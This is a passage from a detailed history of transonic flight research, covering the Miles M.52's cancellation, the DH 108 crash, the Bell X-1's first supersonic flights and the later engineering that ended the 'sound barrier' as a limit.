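The best account of the official reasons for cancelling the M.52 comes from Farnborough staff, who were among the doubters. *Flight Trials of a Rocket-propelled Transonic Research Model* (Swan, Warren and Kell, 1954) reports that as knowledge grew, the aircraft came to seem unlikely to reach the speed of sound. Tunnel tests also showed that it would lose longitudinal stability at high subsonic speeds as seriously as existing aircraft did. In 1945 the ministry ordered rocket-driven models to gain experience without a pilot. It cancelled the M.52 early in 1946, after engineers concluded that a pilot could not escape safely at high speed.

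Lockspeiser's public explanation was the "unknown hazards near the speed of sound". Eric Brown, who expected to fly the M.52 that October, was furious and complained to him in person. A contributor to the online discussion *Miles M.52 and the X-1* suspects that money mattered more, because Lockspeiser wanted to spend a small research budget on ideas that might help civil aircraft earn dollars, and that the risk to the pilot was a tactful excuse. The contributor cites no document for this motive.

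Brinkworth (2010), in *On the aerodynamics of the Miles M.52 (E.24/43)*, traces the dispute over performance to Miles's and Farnborough's different estimates of fuselage drag. A rough calculation shows why this mattered. Miles expected about 3,200 pounds of thrust from the engine and augmenter at Mach 1 and 20,000 feet, where dynamic pressure is 680 pounds per square foot. The fuselage was five feet across, with a frontal area of about 20 square feet. If the estimated drag coefficients, based on that area, differed by 0.05, the drag would differ by about 670 pounds, or a fifth of the thrust.

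Brinkworth concludes that the M.52 had fair prospects of being stable and controllable, and could have supplied vital transonic and early supersonic data when no other source existed. He adds that the engine needed more development for the aircraft to reach its full potential. Key.Aero cites newer research that casts serious doubt on the M.52 as a rival to the American X-1.

The M.52 probably lacked the power to pass Mach 1 in level flight, but a research aircraft that could do so only in dives would still have been useful, so the doubts about its speed were a poor reason to cancel it. The doubts about stability and escape were stronger reasons, because a dive would have taken the pilot through the speed range where the tunnel tests predicted trouble. Miles had planned to separate the pilot's nose section with explosive bolts, but this would have helped only if the pilot survived the separation.

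### What passed to the Americans

Dennis Bancroft, Miles's chief aerodynamicist, later claimed that Bell, the maker of the X-1, saw the M.52's drawings and research under a 1944 agreement and sent no American data in return, according to The Engineer's *The supersonic aircraft that never was*. Brown gave much the same account, including a visit by Bell, the NACA and the Army Air Forces in autumn 1944. He also claimed that Bell rescued the X-1 in 1947 by giving it the M.52's tail.

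The claim about the tail is wrong. According to a letter in AVweb's *AVmail* (2016), Bell's specification had always called for an adjustable stabiliser, and the X-1 kept a separate elevator. Americans also had their own reasons to move the whole tail. Erickson had tested a movable stabiliser on the P-38 model at Ames by April 1943, before Miles had a contract. By March 1945 the NACA had reported on flights with an all-moving tail.

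The visit is harder to rule out. A critic of Brown in the online discussion says it never took place and Millikan was the first visitor from outside Britain. Millikan left without drawings and had to sketch the aircraft from memory. He told the US Navy that the design offered American designers little, though he thought the wing and tail might interest them. Bancroft and Brown were both close to the project, but no record from the time supports either account, and Brown's mistake about the tail makes him a less reliable witness.

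### Rocket models in place of a pilot

The models were three-tenths the size of the M.52. Vickers first planned to use simple solid-fuel rockets, but the available ones were too small. The engineers switched to a liquid-fuel motor, which made the flight long enough to need an autopilot and a radio transmitter for the measurements. Building the test vehicle took months instead of weeks. A Mosquito bomber was to carry each model to about 36,000 feet and release it near the Isles of Scilly.

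The first model fell into the Bristol Channel in 1947, before it could be launched. The Mosquito carrying it had flown into a storm cloud and gone out of control, and the lug holding the model broke, as it was designed to do at 4.5 g.

The engineers launched the second model on 8 October 1947. It rolled onto its back, and its motor exploded. The two propellants were supposed to ignite on contact, and had done so in a ground test. But the fuel system had become very cold during the long climb, and the air pressure at 35,000 feet was low. Both delayed ignition, so the propellants collected in the chamber before they caught fire.

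Farnborough then worked up to the launch height with wingless versions. Two failed to ignite. After changes to the heating and the combustion chamber, one worked at 25,000 feet, but the next blew off much of its rear fuselage at 35,000. A torch that produced an 18-inch flame solved the problem.

The third model flew on 9 October 1948 and reached Mach 1.38. Its drag coefficient rose to as much as five times the low-speed value, and the measurements agreed reasonably well with tunnel tests. Above Mach 1.15 the tail needed a more negative angle than low-speed tests implied, probably because the wing's lift had moved back.

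The flight also showed how wrong a pilot's airspeed reading could be. Near Mach 1, the pressure at the static holes was too high by about 0.3 times the dynamic pressure. By the formula above, an uncorrected instrument with that error would read Mach 0.83 at a true Mach 1. At about Mach 1.10, a shock wave ahead of the body passed the holes, and the error vanished almost at once. Swan and colleagues recommended placing the holes two or three body diameters ahead of the nose.

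The flight did not settle the argument over the M.52. The model used a rocket and lacked the full-size aircraft's ring-shaped air intake, so it could not show whether the jet engine could overcome the drag. An autopilot flew it, and the engineers would have needed another flight with a different centre of gravity to measure how much stability was left. They had already decided to end the programme because simpler rockets launched from the ground gave the same information more cheaply. They judged that about 100 seconds of useful flight did not justify months of work.

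### The DH 108

Turner and colleagues had suggested that an aircraft without a tail might have less trouble at high Mach numbers. The tailless DH 108 first flew on 15 May 1946. It had a swept wing with hinged surfaces on the trailing edge, called elevons, that served as both elevators and ailerons. The chief test pilot was Geoffrey de Havilland, the son of the company's founder.

Aviation Trivia (2011) reports that neither of the first two aircraft showed the poor stalling behaviour that the company had predicted. De Havilland flew the second, TG306, to 630 mph at altitude without difficulty, and the company decided to try to break the world speed record of 616 mph. A record attempt had to be flown at low altitude, so the company chose its next step partly to suit the record and partly on the results of earlier flights.

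On 27 September 1946 de Havilland took TG306 up to test its control near the speed of sound at 5,000 feet. He dived from 10,000 feet and reached 654 mph, according to Thunder and Lightnings' *Test Flying Memorial*. The aircraft then became violently unstable and broke up over the Thames Estuary, killing him. The table compares this flight with an earlier practice run and with flight at Mach 1 at high altitude.

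| Condition | Speed (mph) | Mach number | Dynamic pressure (pounds per square foot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice run, 9,000 feet | 637 | 0.86 | 790 |
| Fatal flight, 5,000 feet | 654 | 0.87 | 940 |
| Mach 1 at 30,000 feet | 678 | 1.00 | 440 |

The fatal flight was only 17 mph faster than the practice run, but the dynamic pressure was 19 percent higher. At that pressure, an aircraft with 30 pounds of weight per square foot of wing gains about 9 g if its lift coefficient rises by 0.3, which would take a change of roughly four degrees in the angle of attack. De Havilland was also flying at about 5,000 feet, too low to wait for denser air to slow the aircraft.

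Searchers found the wreckage the next day. According to All-Aero's *de Havilland DH 108 Swallow* (2024), the company announced on 7 October that the engine had not caused the accident. Aviation Safety Network says a wing failed first.

Explanations of what overloaded the wing differ. Cliffe History's *De Havilland Swallow Disaster* quotes the manufacturer's report, which relies on high-speed tunnel tests. At high Mach numbers, the elevons lost their effect on pitch and then reversed it, while the nose tended to drop and the aircraft became less stable. The manufacturer thought the aircraft could have nosed over with no possibility of recovery. With the controls reversed, pulling back on the stick would have made this worse.

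Other accounts describe a pitching oscillation that grew until the wings failed. An ordinary tail damps such oscillations because the angle at which it meets the air changes as it moves up and down. A tailless aircraft has much less of this damping. The two explanations differ in how the nose moved, but either motion could have broken the wing within seconds, and the reduced stability found in the tunnel tests would have contributed to both.

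De Havilland continued the research with an improved third aircraft, VW120. In September 1948 the company's test pilot John Derry dived it past Mach 1, a month before Farnborough's rocket model also passed Mach 1. At high altitude, a pilot could reach Mach 1 with less than half the dynamic pressure that TG306 had met at 5,000 feet, and had more height in which to recover. The design was still unsafe, and all three DH 108s eventually crashed, killing their pilots.

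## The Bell X-1 and testing in small steps, 1944 to 1947

Captain Charles Yeager of the US Air Force flew the rocket-powered Bell X-1 (at first called the XS-1) past Mach 1 in October 1947, eleven months before John Derry did so in a dive in a DH 108. The X-1's sponsors had spent most of 1944 disagreeing about how fast it should go and what should power it.

### Jet or rocket

By 1942, Stack's group at Langley expected new fighters to dive faster than its tunnels could test, and doubted that any tunnel would ever be useful above about Mach 0.8. The group wanted an aircraft full of instruments that could reach such speeds in level flight, because the Brewster dive of 1940 had convinced Stack and Becker that collecting data in dives was too dangerous.

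AVweb's *Mach 1 Day* (2020) credits Stack with the idea for the X-1. Becker, who took part in the lunchroom conversations where the idea grew, recalled that no single person originated it, though Stack became its chief promoter at Langley. Ezra Kotcher, a civilian engineer for the Army at Wright Field, proposed a high-speed research aircraft in 1939 and listed a rocket as one way to power it. *Separating the Real From the Imagined* (Gorn, 2000) reports that Kotcher failed to persuade his superiors but kept trying.

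When the Army, the Navy and the NACA met at Langley on 15 March 1944, they had different purposes in mind.

| Sponsor | What it wanted from the aircraft | Preferred engine |
|---|---|---|
| NACA | Data from Mach 0.8 to 1.0 that its tunnels could not supply | Turbojet |
| Army | A step towards faster military aircraft, through Mach 1 and beyond | Rocket |
| Navy | High-speed data, and proof that no impassable barrier existed | Turbojet, following the NACA's advice |

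The NACA argued that a turbojet was safer than a rocket, allowed longer flights for gathering data and, unlike a rocket, would power future military aircraft. Stack thought a rocket aircraft would probably not survive many flights. Melvin Gough, Langley's chief test pilot, said that no NACA pilot would ever fly an aircraft "powered by a damned firecracker".

The Army objected that the NACA's jet design was too slow. Since the Army was paying, it chose a rocket plane instead and began negotiating with Bell in December 1944. It wanted a plane that could fly at least 800 mph, about Mach 1.2, for two to five minutes at 35,000 feet or higher.

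Robert Stanley and R. J. Sandstrom, engineers at Bell, explained the choice of a rocket engine in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Supersonic Research Airplane XS-1 Report No. 1* (1948). They had calculated that existing turbojets could reach only about Mach 0.90, and only near sea level. At that speed the dynamic pressure is about 1,200 pounds per square foot at sea level and 280 at 35,000 feet. A turbojet would therefore have made its fastest runs where the aerodynamic loads were highest, which weakens the NACA's safety argument for a turbojet. A rocket carries its own oxygen and does not lose thrust in thin air.

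Stack turned to the Navy for the aircraft he wanted, and Douglas began work on it in early 1945 as the D-558-1. It barely exceeded Mach 0.83 in level flight. In September 1948 a service fighter, the North American F-86, set a speed record of 671 mph, beating the 650 mph that the D-558-1 had briefly held. F-86 pilots were by then regularly passing Mach 1 in dives. An engine failure on one D-558-1 flight killed an NACA pilot, while the X-1s had a good safety record.

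NACA managers later described the X-1 and D-558-1 as a planned pair, one for passing Mach 1 and the other for studying high subsonic speeds. Becker calls this a myth, because the NACA had argued strongly against the rocket aircraft. The NACA did use the two aircraft in this way, but only after the Army had overruled its objections.

### A thin wing and a movable stabiliser

NACA staff also disagreed about how thick the wing should be. Everyone involved knew that a thin wing delayed the shock stall and made it milder. But Stack wanted a wing 12 percent as thick as its chord, which was average for 1945, so that the aircraft would shock stall at about Mach 0.75 and engineers could compare the flow in flight with their wind tunnel measurements. He argued that doing this in level flight in a very strong aircraft would be far less risky than the dive pull-outs Army test pilots had repeatedly made.

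Robert Gilruth replied that the first aircraft to go deep into this range should have every feature known to make it safer, and Floyd Thompson sided with him. Bell built two sets of wings, 8 and 10 percent thick, with horizontal tails 6 and 8 percent thick, respectively. J. D. Hunley, a NASA historian, explains in a foreword to a set of conference papers by the NACA (1948) that the tail was thinner so that shock waves would not affect the wing and tail at the same time.

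The flights supported Gilruth's case for a thin wing. At Mach 1.1, the aircraft with the thicker wing and tail had 60 percent more drag than the one with the thinner wing and tail. At 30,000 feet, the thicker-winged aircraft barely reached Mach 1.0 on full thrust. A 12-percent wing might well have kept the X-1 below the speed of sound at that height. Comparing tunnel and flight data also mattered most from Mach 0.9 to 1.1, where a thin wing was as useful for this as a thick one. Stack acknowledged in 1965 that the thin wing had been the right choice.

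Bell's engineers could not predict the loads near Mach 1, so they designed the structure to withstand 18 g before it failed. The wing's skin was more than half an inch thick at the root. The engineers expected disturbed air from the wing to cause some of the worst trouble at the tail, so they mounted the stabiliser high to keep it clear. They also made the stabiliser adjustable. With an electric switch on the control wheel, the pilot could turn the whole surface through a range of 15 degrees, at one degree per second. The elevator was still hinged to the stabiliser's back edge.

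Hunley credits the NACA with specifying this feature in case shock waves made the elevator ineffective. Stanley and Sandstrom gave a more general reason, that the aircraft might need large changes of trim. In both accounts, the designers provided a second way to control the nose before anyone knew exactly how the elevator would behave.

### Launching from a bomber

Bell first planned for the X-1 to take off from the ground, with propellants making up almost two-thirds of its weight. In May 1945 the company decided to drop it from a B-29 bomber instead. The NACA objected because it wanted a research aircraft to operate as conventionally as possible. Its managers also expected that an air-launched X-1 could never fly from Langley, and they feared losing control of the programme.

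Bell's case for air launch was stronger. A heavily loaded rocket aircraft would have been dangerous in the first seconds after take-off, while a pilot released at altitude had time to dump his propellants or bail out. Air launch also made up for a smaller propellant load. The pump meant to feed the engine took too long to develop, so Bell used high-pressure nitrogen to force the propellants out of heavy tanks, which cut the propellant load from 8,160 pounds to 4,680. Stanley and Sandstrom wrote that with so little propellant the X-1 would have stayed subsonic if it had taken off from the ground.

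The X-1 made its first drops, without an engine, over Pinecastle, Florida, in early 1946. Nobody was certain it would fall cleanly from the carrier aircraft. Bell used the pressure holes in the X-1's wing to confirm that the air would push the two aircraft apart, and added guide rails in the bomb bay, smeared with fresh red paint that would show any contact. The crew made the first drop with the carrier at low engine power and raised the launch speed on each later flight. After ten glides there was no paint on the X-1.

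Bell's pilot made the first powered flight on 9 December 1946 at Muroc, a dry lake bed in California, and reached Mach 0.795. *General Handling-Qualities Results Obtained During Acceptance Flight Tests of the Bell XS-1*, by Williams, Forsyth and Brown, reports that the aircraft had carried NACA instruments since Bell's acceptance flights.

### Who set the pace

On 30 June 1947 the Army, Bell and the NACA agreed to split the work. The NACA took the aircraft with the thicker wing for a long, systematic study of stability, control and loads. The Army's Flight Test Division (part of the Air Force from September) took the one with the thinner wing and planned to approach Mach 1.1 on consecutive flights, as rapidly as "common sense and technical considerations would permit".

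Charles Hall of the Air Force later explained that the NACA's detailed programme would have taken too long to reach transonic speeds. The two organisations therefore dealt with their dispute over pace largely by running separate programmes. By 9 January 1948, the Air Force had made 16 powered flights and reached Mach 1.35, while the NACA had made two and reached Mach 0.85. Mechanical problems, as well as caution, had delayed the NACA.

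NACA engineers were still closely involved in the faster programme. They supplied its instruments and analysed its data. Before each flight they met the Air Force crew, requested measurements, and advised on what to expect at the next speed. The crew then decided how fast to fly. This is Yeager's account from 1948. Corneliussen writes that Langley's engineers masterminded the X-1's operation, and cites the historian Richard Hallion's view that the NACA had "virtual total control" of the research. That may be fair about the data, but Yeager is the better witness on who chose the speed.

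The instruments recorded airspeed, altitude, acceleration, the loads on the tail and the positions of the controls. Some also radioed their readings to the ground in case the aircraft did not return. Measuring the Mach number took particular care because the aircraft disturbed the pressure at its own static ports. Engineers tracked the X-1 by radar to find its true height, and worked out the air pressure there from measurements made just before or after the run. They then compared this with the pressure recorded on board to find the error. They thought their Mach numbers above 1.0 were correct to within 0.04.

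### From Mach 0.8 to 0.96

Yeager began with glides on 6 August 1947 and flew under power from 29 August. After each drop he lit the four rocket chambers, climbed at about Mach 0.85, and shut down two of them to level off before accelerating. Full thrust lasted only about two minutes, so he had time for one planned manoeuvre on a flight above Mach 0.90.

The next table follows his account in the U.S. Air Force report, which gives Mach numbers as corrected by the NACA.

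| Mach number | What Yeager found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.87 | Slight nose-down tendency | One or two degrees of elevator |
| 0.87 | Light buffeting, right wing heavy | About three degrees of aileron |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | Nose tended to rise, buffeting became quite severe | A faster motor for the stabiliser |
| 0.94 | Nose tended to drop again | About three degrees of up elevator |
| 0.94 to 0.96 | Elevator and rudder lost almost all effect, buffeting died away | A flight to test the stabiliser |

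*Results Obtained During Accelerated Transonic Tests of the Bell XS-1 Airplane*, by Drake, McLaughlin and Goodman, reports instrument measurements up to Mach 0.92. It describes the buffeting as very mild, with loads on the tail of less than 250 pounds at the higher speeds. Yeager was probably describing how the buffeting felt rather than its effect on the structure, which the paper describes.

The X-1 team also measured the elevator's effectiveness. Yeager flew with the stabiliser at 1.0 degree and again at 2.2 degrees, and they compared how far he had to move the elevator at each setting. The further he had to move it, the less effective it was. The elevator lost about half its effectiveness relative to the stabiliser between Mach 0.70 and 0.87. Yeager stopped at Mach 0.88 with the 1.0-degree setting because it needed so much elevator force and movement, but he reached Mach 0.92 with the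 2.2-degree setting.

Pressure measurements on the wing, which De Beeler of the NACA presented in May 1948, show why the nose dropped, rose and dropped again. The shock wave on the upper surface first moved back, which shifted the centre of lift from 25 percent of the chord at Mach 0.75 to 41 percent at 0.85 and pushed the nose down. The upper shock then stayed still while another formed underneath and moved back. The suction ahead of this lower shock pulled the rear of the wing down, so the centre of lift returned to about 25 percent by Mach 0.88. The upper shock then moved again, and the centre of lift reached 48 percent at 0.95. The rearward shift in the centre of lift, which popular histories wrongly blame for the P-38's tuck, was therefore important on the X-1.

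After reaching about Mach 0.92, the team paused to replace the stabiliser's motor because tests of models suggested that its rate of one degree per second would be too slow at higher speeds. The new motor moved the stabiliser at two degrees per second. When Yeager first tried it, he overshot the setting he wanted by half a degree.

### The elevator stops working

*In General Yeager's words* gives Yeager's later account of a flight he dated to 8 October 1947. He recalled that at Mach 0.94 he pulled back on the control wheel and nothing happened. The wheel felt as though its cables had snapped. He shut down the engine, dumped the remaining propellants and landed, expecting never to fly the X-1 again.

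In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Chuck Yeager explained that a shock wave formed on the thickest part of the X-1's stabiliser at about Mach 0.88 and moved back as the speed rose, until it reached the elevator's hinge. With supersonic air ahead of the hinge, the elevator lost much of its effect. A one-piece tail like the M.52's avoids this problem, and the X-1's stabiliser could also turn as a whole. The P-38's elevator, by contrast, kept its effect but could not overcome the aircraft's increased stability.

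Hubert Drake measured the loss of elevator effectiveness in the NACA's thicker-winged X-1. At Mach 0.99, moving the elevator through three-quarters of its travel changed the acceleration by only about 0.7 g. The stabiliser was about 35 percent as effective as it had been at Mach 0.82, and the elevator had lost a further 75 percent of its effectiveness relative to the stabiliser. Combined, these two losses left the elevator with roughly a tenth of its usual effect.

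Drake found the elevator weakest at Mach 0.99, while Yeager reported that it failed between 0.94 and 0.96 and recovered by 0.98 or 0.99. The thicker tail on Drake's aircraft is an unlikely explanation, since it should have developed shock waves at a lower Mach number. Errors in Yeager's airspeed readings may explain more of the difference. His dial took its pressure from a boom on the nose, where the NACA later found an error that rose from about 6 percent of the impact pressure (the difference between the pitot and static pressures) at low Mach numbers to 15 percent at about Mach 1.07. At a true Mach 0.99, an error of 7 to 10 percent would make the dial read 0.92 to 0.94.

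The "0.94" in Yeager's later accounts may therefore be a dial reading. His 1948 figures were supposed to be corrected ones, but the NACA was still working out the corrections. Walter Williams, who led the NACA's team at Muroc, also showed results from an undated run at 37,000 feet that reached about Mach 1.00. If this was the flight on which the elevator failed, Yeager was much closer to the speed of sound than he knew.

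### 14 October 1947

The next flight was meant to test whether the stabiliser still worked. Yeager moved it slightly and back at Mach 0.84, 0.88 and 0.95, and felt about the same acceleration each time. He then left it at two degrees and let the speed increase. At about 0.98 or 0.99 the elevator and rudder began to work again and the aircraft flew smoothly, which gave him the confidence to continue. The Mach meter reached 1.02, paused, and jumped to 1.06. He attributed the pause to shock waves at the static port. He shut down the engine, having used three of its four chambers.

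Yeager was at about 42,000 feet, where Mach 1.06 is 700 mph. The dynamic pressure was about 280 pounds per square foot, less than a third of the pressure on Geoffrey de Havilland's DH 108 when it broke up at 5,000 feet.

This was the ninth powered flight, and its last step was larger than those just before it. By Yeager's figures, he had gone from Mach 0.96 to about 1.06 without stopping for the engineers to analyse the data. His main safeguard was that he was not diving, so he could slow the aircraft by shutting down the engine. Drake made the same point in the NACA papers. If a pilot had lost elevator control in a dive, gravity would have kept pulling the aircraft down even with the engine off. He would have needed the stabiliser to recover, with a risk of pulling up too violently.

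As the X-1 slowed through about Mach 0.98, Yeager felt a single sharp bump, which recurred on every later supersonic flight. Drake traced a similar bump in the other X-1 to the elevator. While the elevator had no effect, a pilot could hold it at the wrong angle without noticing, and the aircraft jolted when it began to work again.

After this flight the Air Force took larger steps. On 6 November Yeager reached Mach 1.35 in a shallow dive at 48,000 feet, with one rocket chamber out of action. The government did not announce the October flight until the following June.

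### Did the X-1 find anything unexpected?

Becker was sceptical about the reason for building the X-1. The NACA had said it was needed because wind tunnels could not work above about Mach 0.8, but engineers had largely got round the choking that caused this limit before the X-1 flew at transonic speeds. He thought the flights were mainly valuable for confirming the ground methods and freeing designers from their fear of the speed of sound. He added that the first transonic flights had shown "no unexpected occurrences".

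He was right about choking up to about Mach 0.92 or 0.95. The model tests that guided the X-1's flights matched its general changes in trim up to about Mach 0.94. But the elevator was weakest in the range that closed tunnels still could not cover, where the substitute methods often disagreed. So the X-1 did provide data that no ground test could reliably supply, but over a narrower range of speeds than its sponsors had expected.

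The claim that nothing unexpected happened is harder to accept, because Walter Williams told the January 1948 conference that beyond Mach 0.94 the X-1 had trim changes "not previously expected", including a nose-up change around Mach 1.0 much larger than the earlier ones. Both X-1s also swung from side to side in a poorly damped oscillation that interfered with precise flying. Tunnel tests and calculations had indicated that the X-1 would be well clear of any such instability, and by May engineers had only a probable cause.

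The smoother version of events appeared as early as the same January conference, where Stanley and Sandstrom said the X-1 had flown without abrupt changes in trim, although Yeager and Williams described several.

Becker's statement is true in the weaker sense that the designers had allowed for everything that happened. They did not know when the elevator would fail or how completely, but they had good reason to worry about the tail. Some of the protection was general, such as the strong structure, the high altitude and an engine the pilot could shut down. A 1956 remark by Hugh Dryden, by then the NACA's director, describes the X-1's flights better than Becker's statement does. Dryden said that research flights served to reveal "the overlooked and the unexpected problems" as well as to separate real problems from imagined ones.

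The flights also left much untested. The largest elevator force Yeager needed was 25.5 pounds, at 49,000 feet. Williams calculated that the same manoeuvre at sea level would take about 223 pounds, and that a typical fighter's larger elevator would make the forces four times heavier.

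## How the sound barrier stopped being a limit, 1945 to 1956

The X-1 passed Mach 1 with about two minutes of full thrust, after a bomber had carried it to altitude. No fighter in service in 1947 could pass Mach 1 in level flight. Newspapers called the obstacle the "sound barrier". According to a widely repeated story, the phrase dates from 1935, when W. F. Hilton of Britain's National Physical Laboratory showed a journalist a graph of a wing's drag and remarked that the drag shot up like a barrier near the speed of sound. The next day's papers shortened his remark to "the sound barrier".

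Hilton was describing a steep rise in drag, which an aircraft with enough thrust can overcome. Engineers knew that shells flew faster than sound, and they doubted only that a piloted, winged aircraft could do so with the engines of the time. Much of the public imagined a physical wall that a pilot could get through with the right trick. In the 1952 British film *The Sound Barrier*, the pilot survives by pushing the stick in the opposite direction from normal. Tunnel tests of the DH 108 had shown that controls could reverse on some aircraft, but Yeager did not use this trick in the X-1.

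The single word covered several problems, and engineers solved them separately.

| Problem | What solved or reduced it |
|---|---|
| Too little engine power | Rockets, then turbojets with afterburners |
| Steep rise in drag | Thin wings, swept wings, the area rule |
| Loss of pitch control | Hydraulically powered tails that move as a whole |
| Lack of test data | Research aircraft, rocket models, slotted wind tunnels |

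### The piston engine's share

The power needed to fly equals drag times speed. The P-39's drag coefficient almost tripled between Mach 0.62 and 0.80, so flying at the higher speed at the same height would have taken about six times the power, more than a piston engine could supply. Each stroke draws in a fixed volume of air, so the engine's power hardly rises as the aircraft goes faster, and the propeller turns a smaller share of that power into thrust once its blades suffer shock losses.

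A turbojet takes in more air the faster it flies, and the air arrives partly compressed. In an ideal intake, the pressure is about 50 percent higher than in the surrounding air at Mach 0.8, and about 90 percent higher at Mach 1. A jet with a constant thrust of 4,000 pounds delivers 3,200 horsepower at 300 mph and 6,400 at 600 mph.

Becker recalled standing beside Langley's runway in 1944 as the XP-59A, the first American jet, flew past at nearly 400 mph. He and his colleagues realised that its engine could get an aircraft through the transonic range. He concluded that the barrier was "as much a piston engine barrier as an aerodynamic barrier". This is a fair description of level flight, but in the wartime dives gravity supplied ample thrust and the pilots lost control anyway.

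Becker also criticised the NACA for spending the late 1930s working towards a 550-mph propeller aircraft. The Me 262 reached about that speed with jet engines in 1944. He thought the agency could have assigned a few of its more imaginative people to new engines, unusual shapes and transonic tunnels, because even in 1936 it was predictable that raising the critical Mach number would soon stop bringing gains.

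The first turbojets were too weak for supersonic flight, so Bell's engineers chose a rocket for the X-1. In the early 1950s, afterburners supplied much of the missing thrust by burning extra fuel in the jet's exhaust, but fuel consumption was very high.

### Lift comes back

Engineers had also feared that a wing would work badly at every speed from the shock stall up to Mach 1. Antonio Ferri, an Italian aerodynamicist, arrived at Langley in 1944 with measurements that contradicted this. He had tested aerofoils up to about Mach 0.94 in a tunnel with solid sides and an open top and bottom. At about Mach 0.9, they regained most of the lift they had lost in the shock stall.

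German tests up to Mach 0.92 and the first pressure measurements in Langley's annular tunnel agreed with him. As speed rises, the shock wave moves back along the wing. By about Mach 0.95 it has usually reached the trailing edge, and the air can then follow the surface all the way. In 1948 Becker put the shock stall at roughly Mach 0.75 to 0.95. This fits Yeager's report that the X-1's buffeting died away between Mach 0.94 and 0.96.

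Ferri's tunnel design was as useful as his data. Langley rebuilt a small tunnel in the same way and in 1948 tested aerofoils in it at a nominal Mach 1. Photographs taken the next year showed the shock waves behind the trailing edge, and the measured pressures closely matched those on the X-1's wing. Designers now had reliable data for wing sections at Mach 1, but they still could not test a complete aircraft in a tunnel at that speed.

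### Sweeping the wing

A thin wing reduces the drag rise, as the two X-1s showed, but it is hard to make strong and leaves little room for fuel. A swept wing gives some of the same benefit without being as thin.

Imagine a very long, straight wing in an airstream, and slide it sideways along its own length. Apart from friction, the sliding changes nothing, because the wing pushes no extra air aside. Yet an observer on the wing now sees the air arrive at an angle and at a higher speed, just as it does on a swept wing. The pressures must therefore depend only on the part of the flow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge. If Λ is the angle of sweep,

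Mach number across the wing = flight Mach number × cos Λ

Sweep can therefore raise the critical Mach number by a factor of up to 1/cos Λ. The table applies this to a wing whose critical Mach number is 0.70 without sweep, on an aircraft that needs a lift coefficient of 0.20.

| Sweep | Critical Mach number in theory | Lift coefficient based on the flow across the wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.70 | 0.20 |
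| 18° (Me 262) | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 35° (F-86) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The last column shows one reason real wings gain less. Only the flow across the wing produces lift, and its dynamic pressure is lower by a factor of cos² Λ, so the wing needs a higher lift coefficient to carry the same weight. That speeds up the air over the top and lowers the critical Mach number, which offsets part of the gain. The theory also assumes an infinitely long wing. Where the left and right wings meet, the air cannot slide sideways, so that part behaves more like a straight wing. A real swept wing's critical Mach number lies between the straight wing's value and the theoretical limit.

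Sweep also makes slow flight harder. The sideways flow carries slow air from the boundary layer out to the tips, so the tips tend to stall first. On a swept-back wing the tips lie behind the centre of gravity, so when they lose lift the nose rises, which deepens the stall.

Busemann presented a paper on wings at supersonic speeds in Rome in 1935, but the Americans at the meeting did not follow it up. German researchers did, and from 1939 they secretly tested swept wings at speeds below Mach 1. Early in 1945, Robert T. Jones, an aerodynamicist at Langley, worked out the principle independently. Theodorsen, who had once dismissed the first photographs of shock waves as an illusion, also doubted Jones's reasoning, and Langley held back Jones's report until experiments supported it. American teams found the German results in the spring of 1945.

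North American Aviation first designed the fighter that became the F-86 with a straight wing, but its estimated top speed was below the 600 mph that the Army wanted. The company accepted a delay of about a year to sweep the wing by 35 degrees. The F-86 first flew on 1 October 1947, two weeks before Yeager's supersonic flight. It could pass Mach 1 in a dive but not in level flight, so sweep had moved the drag rise to a higher speed without removing it.

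### Moving the whole tail

The X-1 had shown that an adjustable stabiliser could control pitch when the elevator could not. But its pilot moved the stabiliser with a switch, which was too slow and awkward for combat. A fighter pilot needed to move it with the control stick.

The early F-86A had an ordinary elevator, and its pilots lost much of their ability to raise or lower the nose near Mach 1. On the F-86E, which first flew in 1950, North American linked the stabiliser and elevator so that they moved together with the stick. Hydraulic power moved both surfaces, so the pilot no longer had to overcome the air's force on the tail.

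This removed the heavy stick forces that had trapped wartime pilots, but also the warning those forces gave. Lockheed's servo tabs had shown that an elevator that moved too easily could be dangerous at low altitude. North American therefore added springs and weights that made the stick heavier as the pilot maneuvered harder. The Soviet MiG-15, which the F-86 fought over Korea, kept a separate, manually operated elevator, and F-86E pilots had much better control than MiG-15 pilots at high Mach numbers.

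North American's next fighter, the F-100, had a one-piece tail with no elevator, a wing swept 45 degrees and an engine with an afterburner. It passed Mach 1 in level flight on its first flight, in May 1953.

### Slots in the tunnel wall

By then Langley had a large tunnel that could run through Mach 1. Solid tunnel walls make the air beside a model move too fast, while an open jet bulges too easily and makes it move too slowly. Several researchers had suggested that a wall with the right mix of solid and open parts would cancel the two errors.

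Ray Wright, a Langley physicist with a talent for mathematics, set out in 1945 to calculate that mixture for a round tunnel with slots running along the stream. Wright and Ward (1955), in *NACA Transonic Wind-Tunnel Test Sections*, give the theory. Wright replaced the model with a doublet, a mathematical source and sink of air placed very close together, which pushes the stream aside as a small rounded body would. Let φ be the velocity potential of that disturbance and φ* the extra potential that the walls cause. The conditions at the wall are

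at the slots: φ + φ* = 0

at the solid strips: ∂(φ + φ*)/∂r = 0

where r is the distance from the tunnel's centre line. The slots open into a tank of still air, so the pressure along them cannot vary. No air can pass through the solid strips, so the outward speed there must be zero.

These conditions lead to an infinite set of simultaneous equations. Wright solved the first four for a tunnel with ten slots, and guessed from the trend that the walls' effect on the speed at the centre would vanish with about one-eighth of the circumference open. He could not prove that adding equations would leave the answer unchanged, and he thought his mathematics "sloppy". A relay computer at Bell Telephone Laboratories later solved 14 equations and gave nearly the same result. Wieselsberger, in an earlier German calculation for a tunnel with two openings, had found that 46 percent of the circumference should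 be open, which would have taken far more power.

The theory assumed air of constant density, but Wright argued that it also applied at high speed. Compressibility multiplies the error from the walls by 1/(1 − M²)^1.5, so an error of zero stays zero. However, the error is zero only at the centre. At Mach 0.98 the factor is about 127, so an error of 0.01 percent away from the centre would grow to more than 1 percent. Models therefore still had to be small close to Mach 1.

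Slots also prevent a model from choking the tunnel. When the gap between the model and the walls cannot carry all the air, the excess flows out through the slots into the tank and returns to the stream behind the model.

Vernon Ward, a Langley engineer, ran the tests in a 12-inch tunnel early in 1947. He used a streamlined body 3.5 inches across, which filled 8.5 percent of the tunnel's cross-section, far too much for an ordinary high-speed test.

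| Walls | Highest Mach number with the body in place | Where the air choked |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.72 | Beside the body |
| Open jet | 0.89 | Where the stream left the test section |
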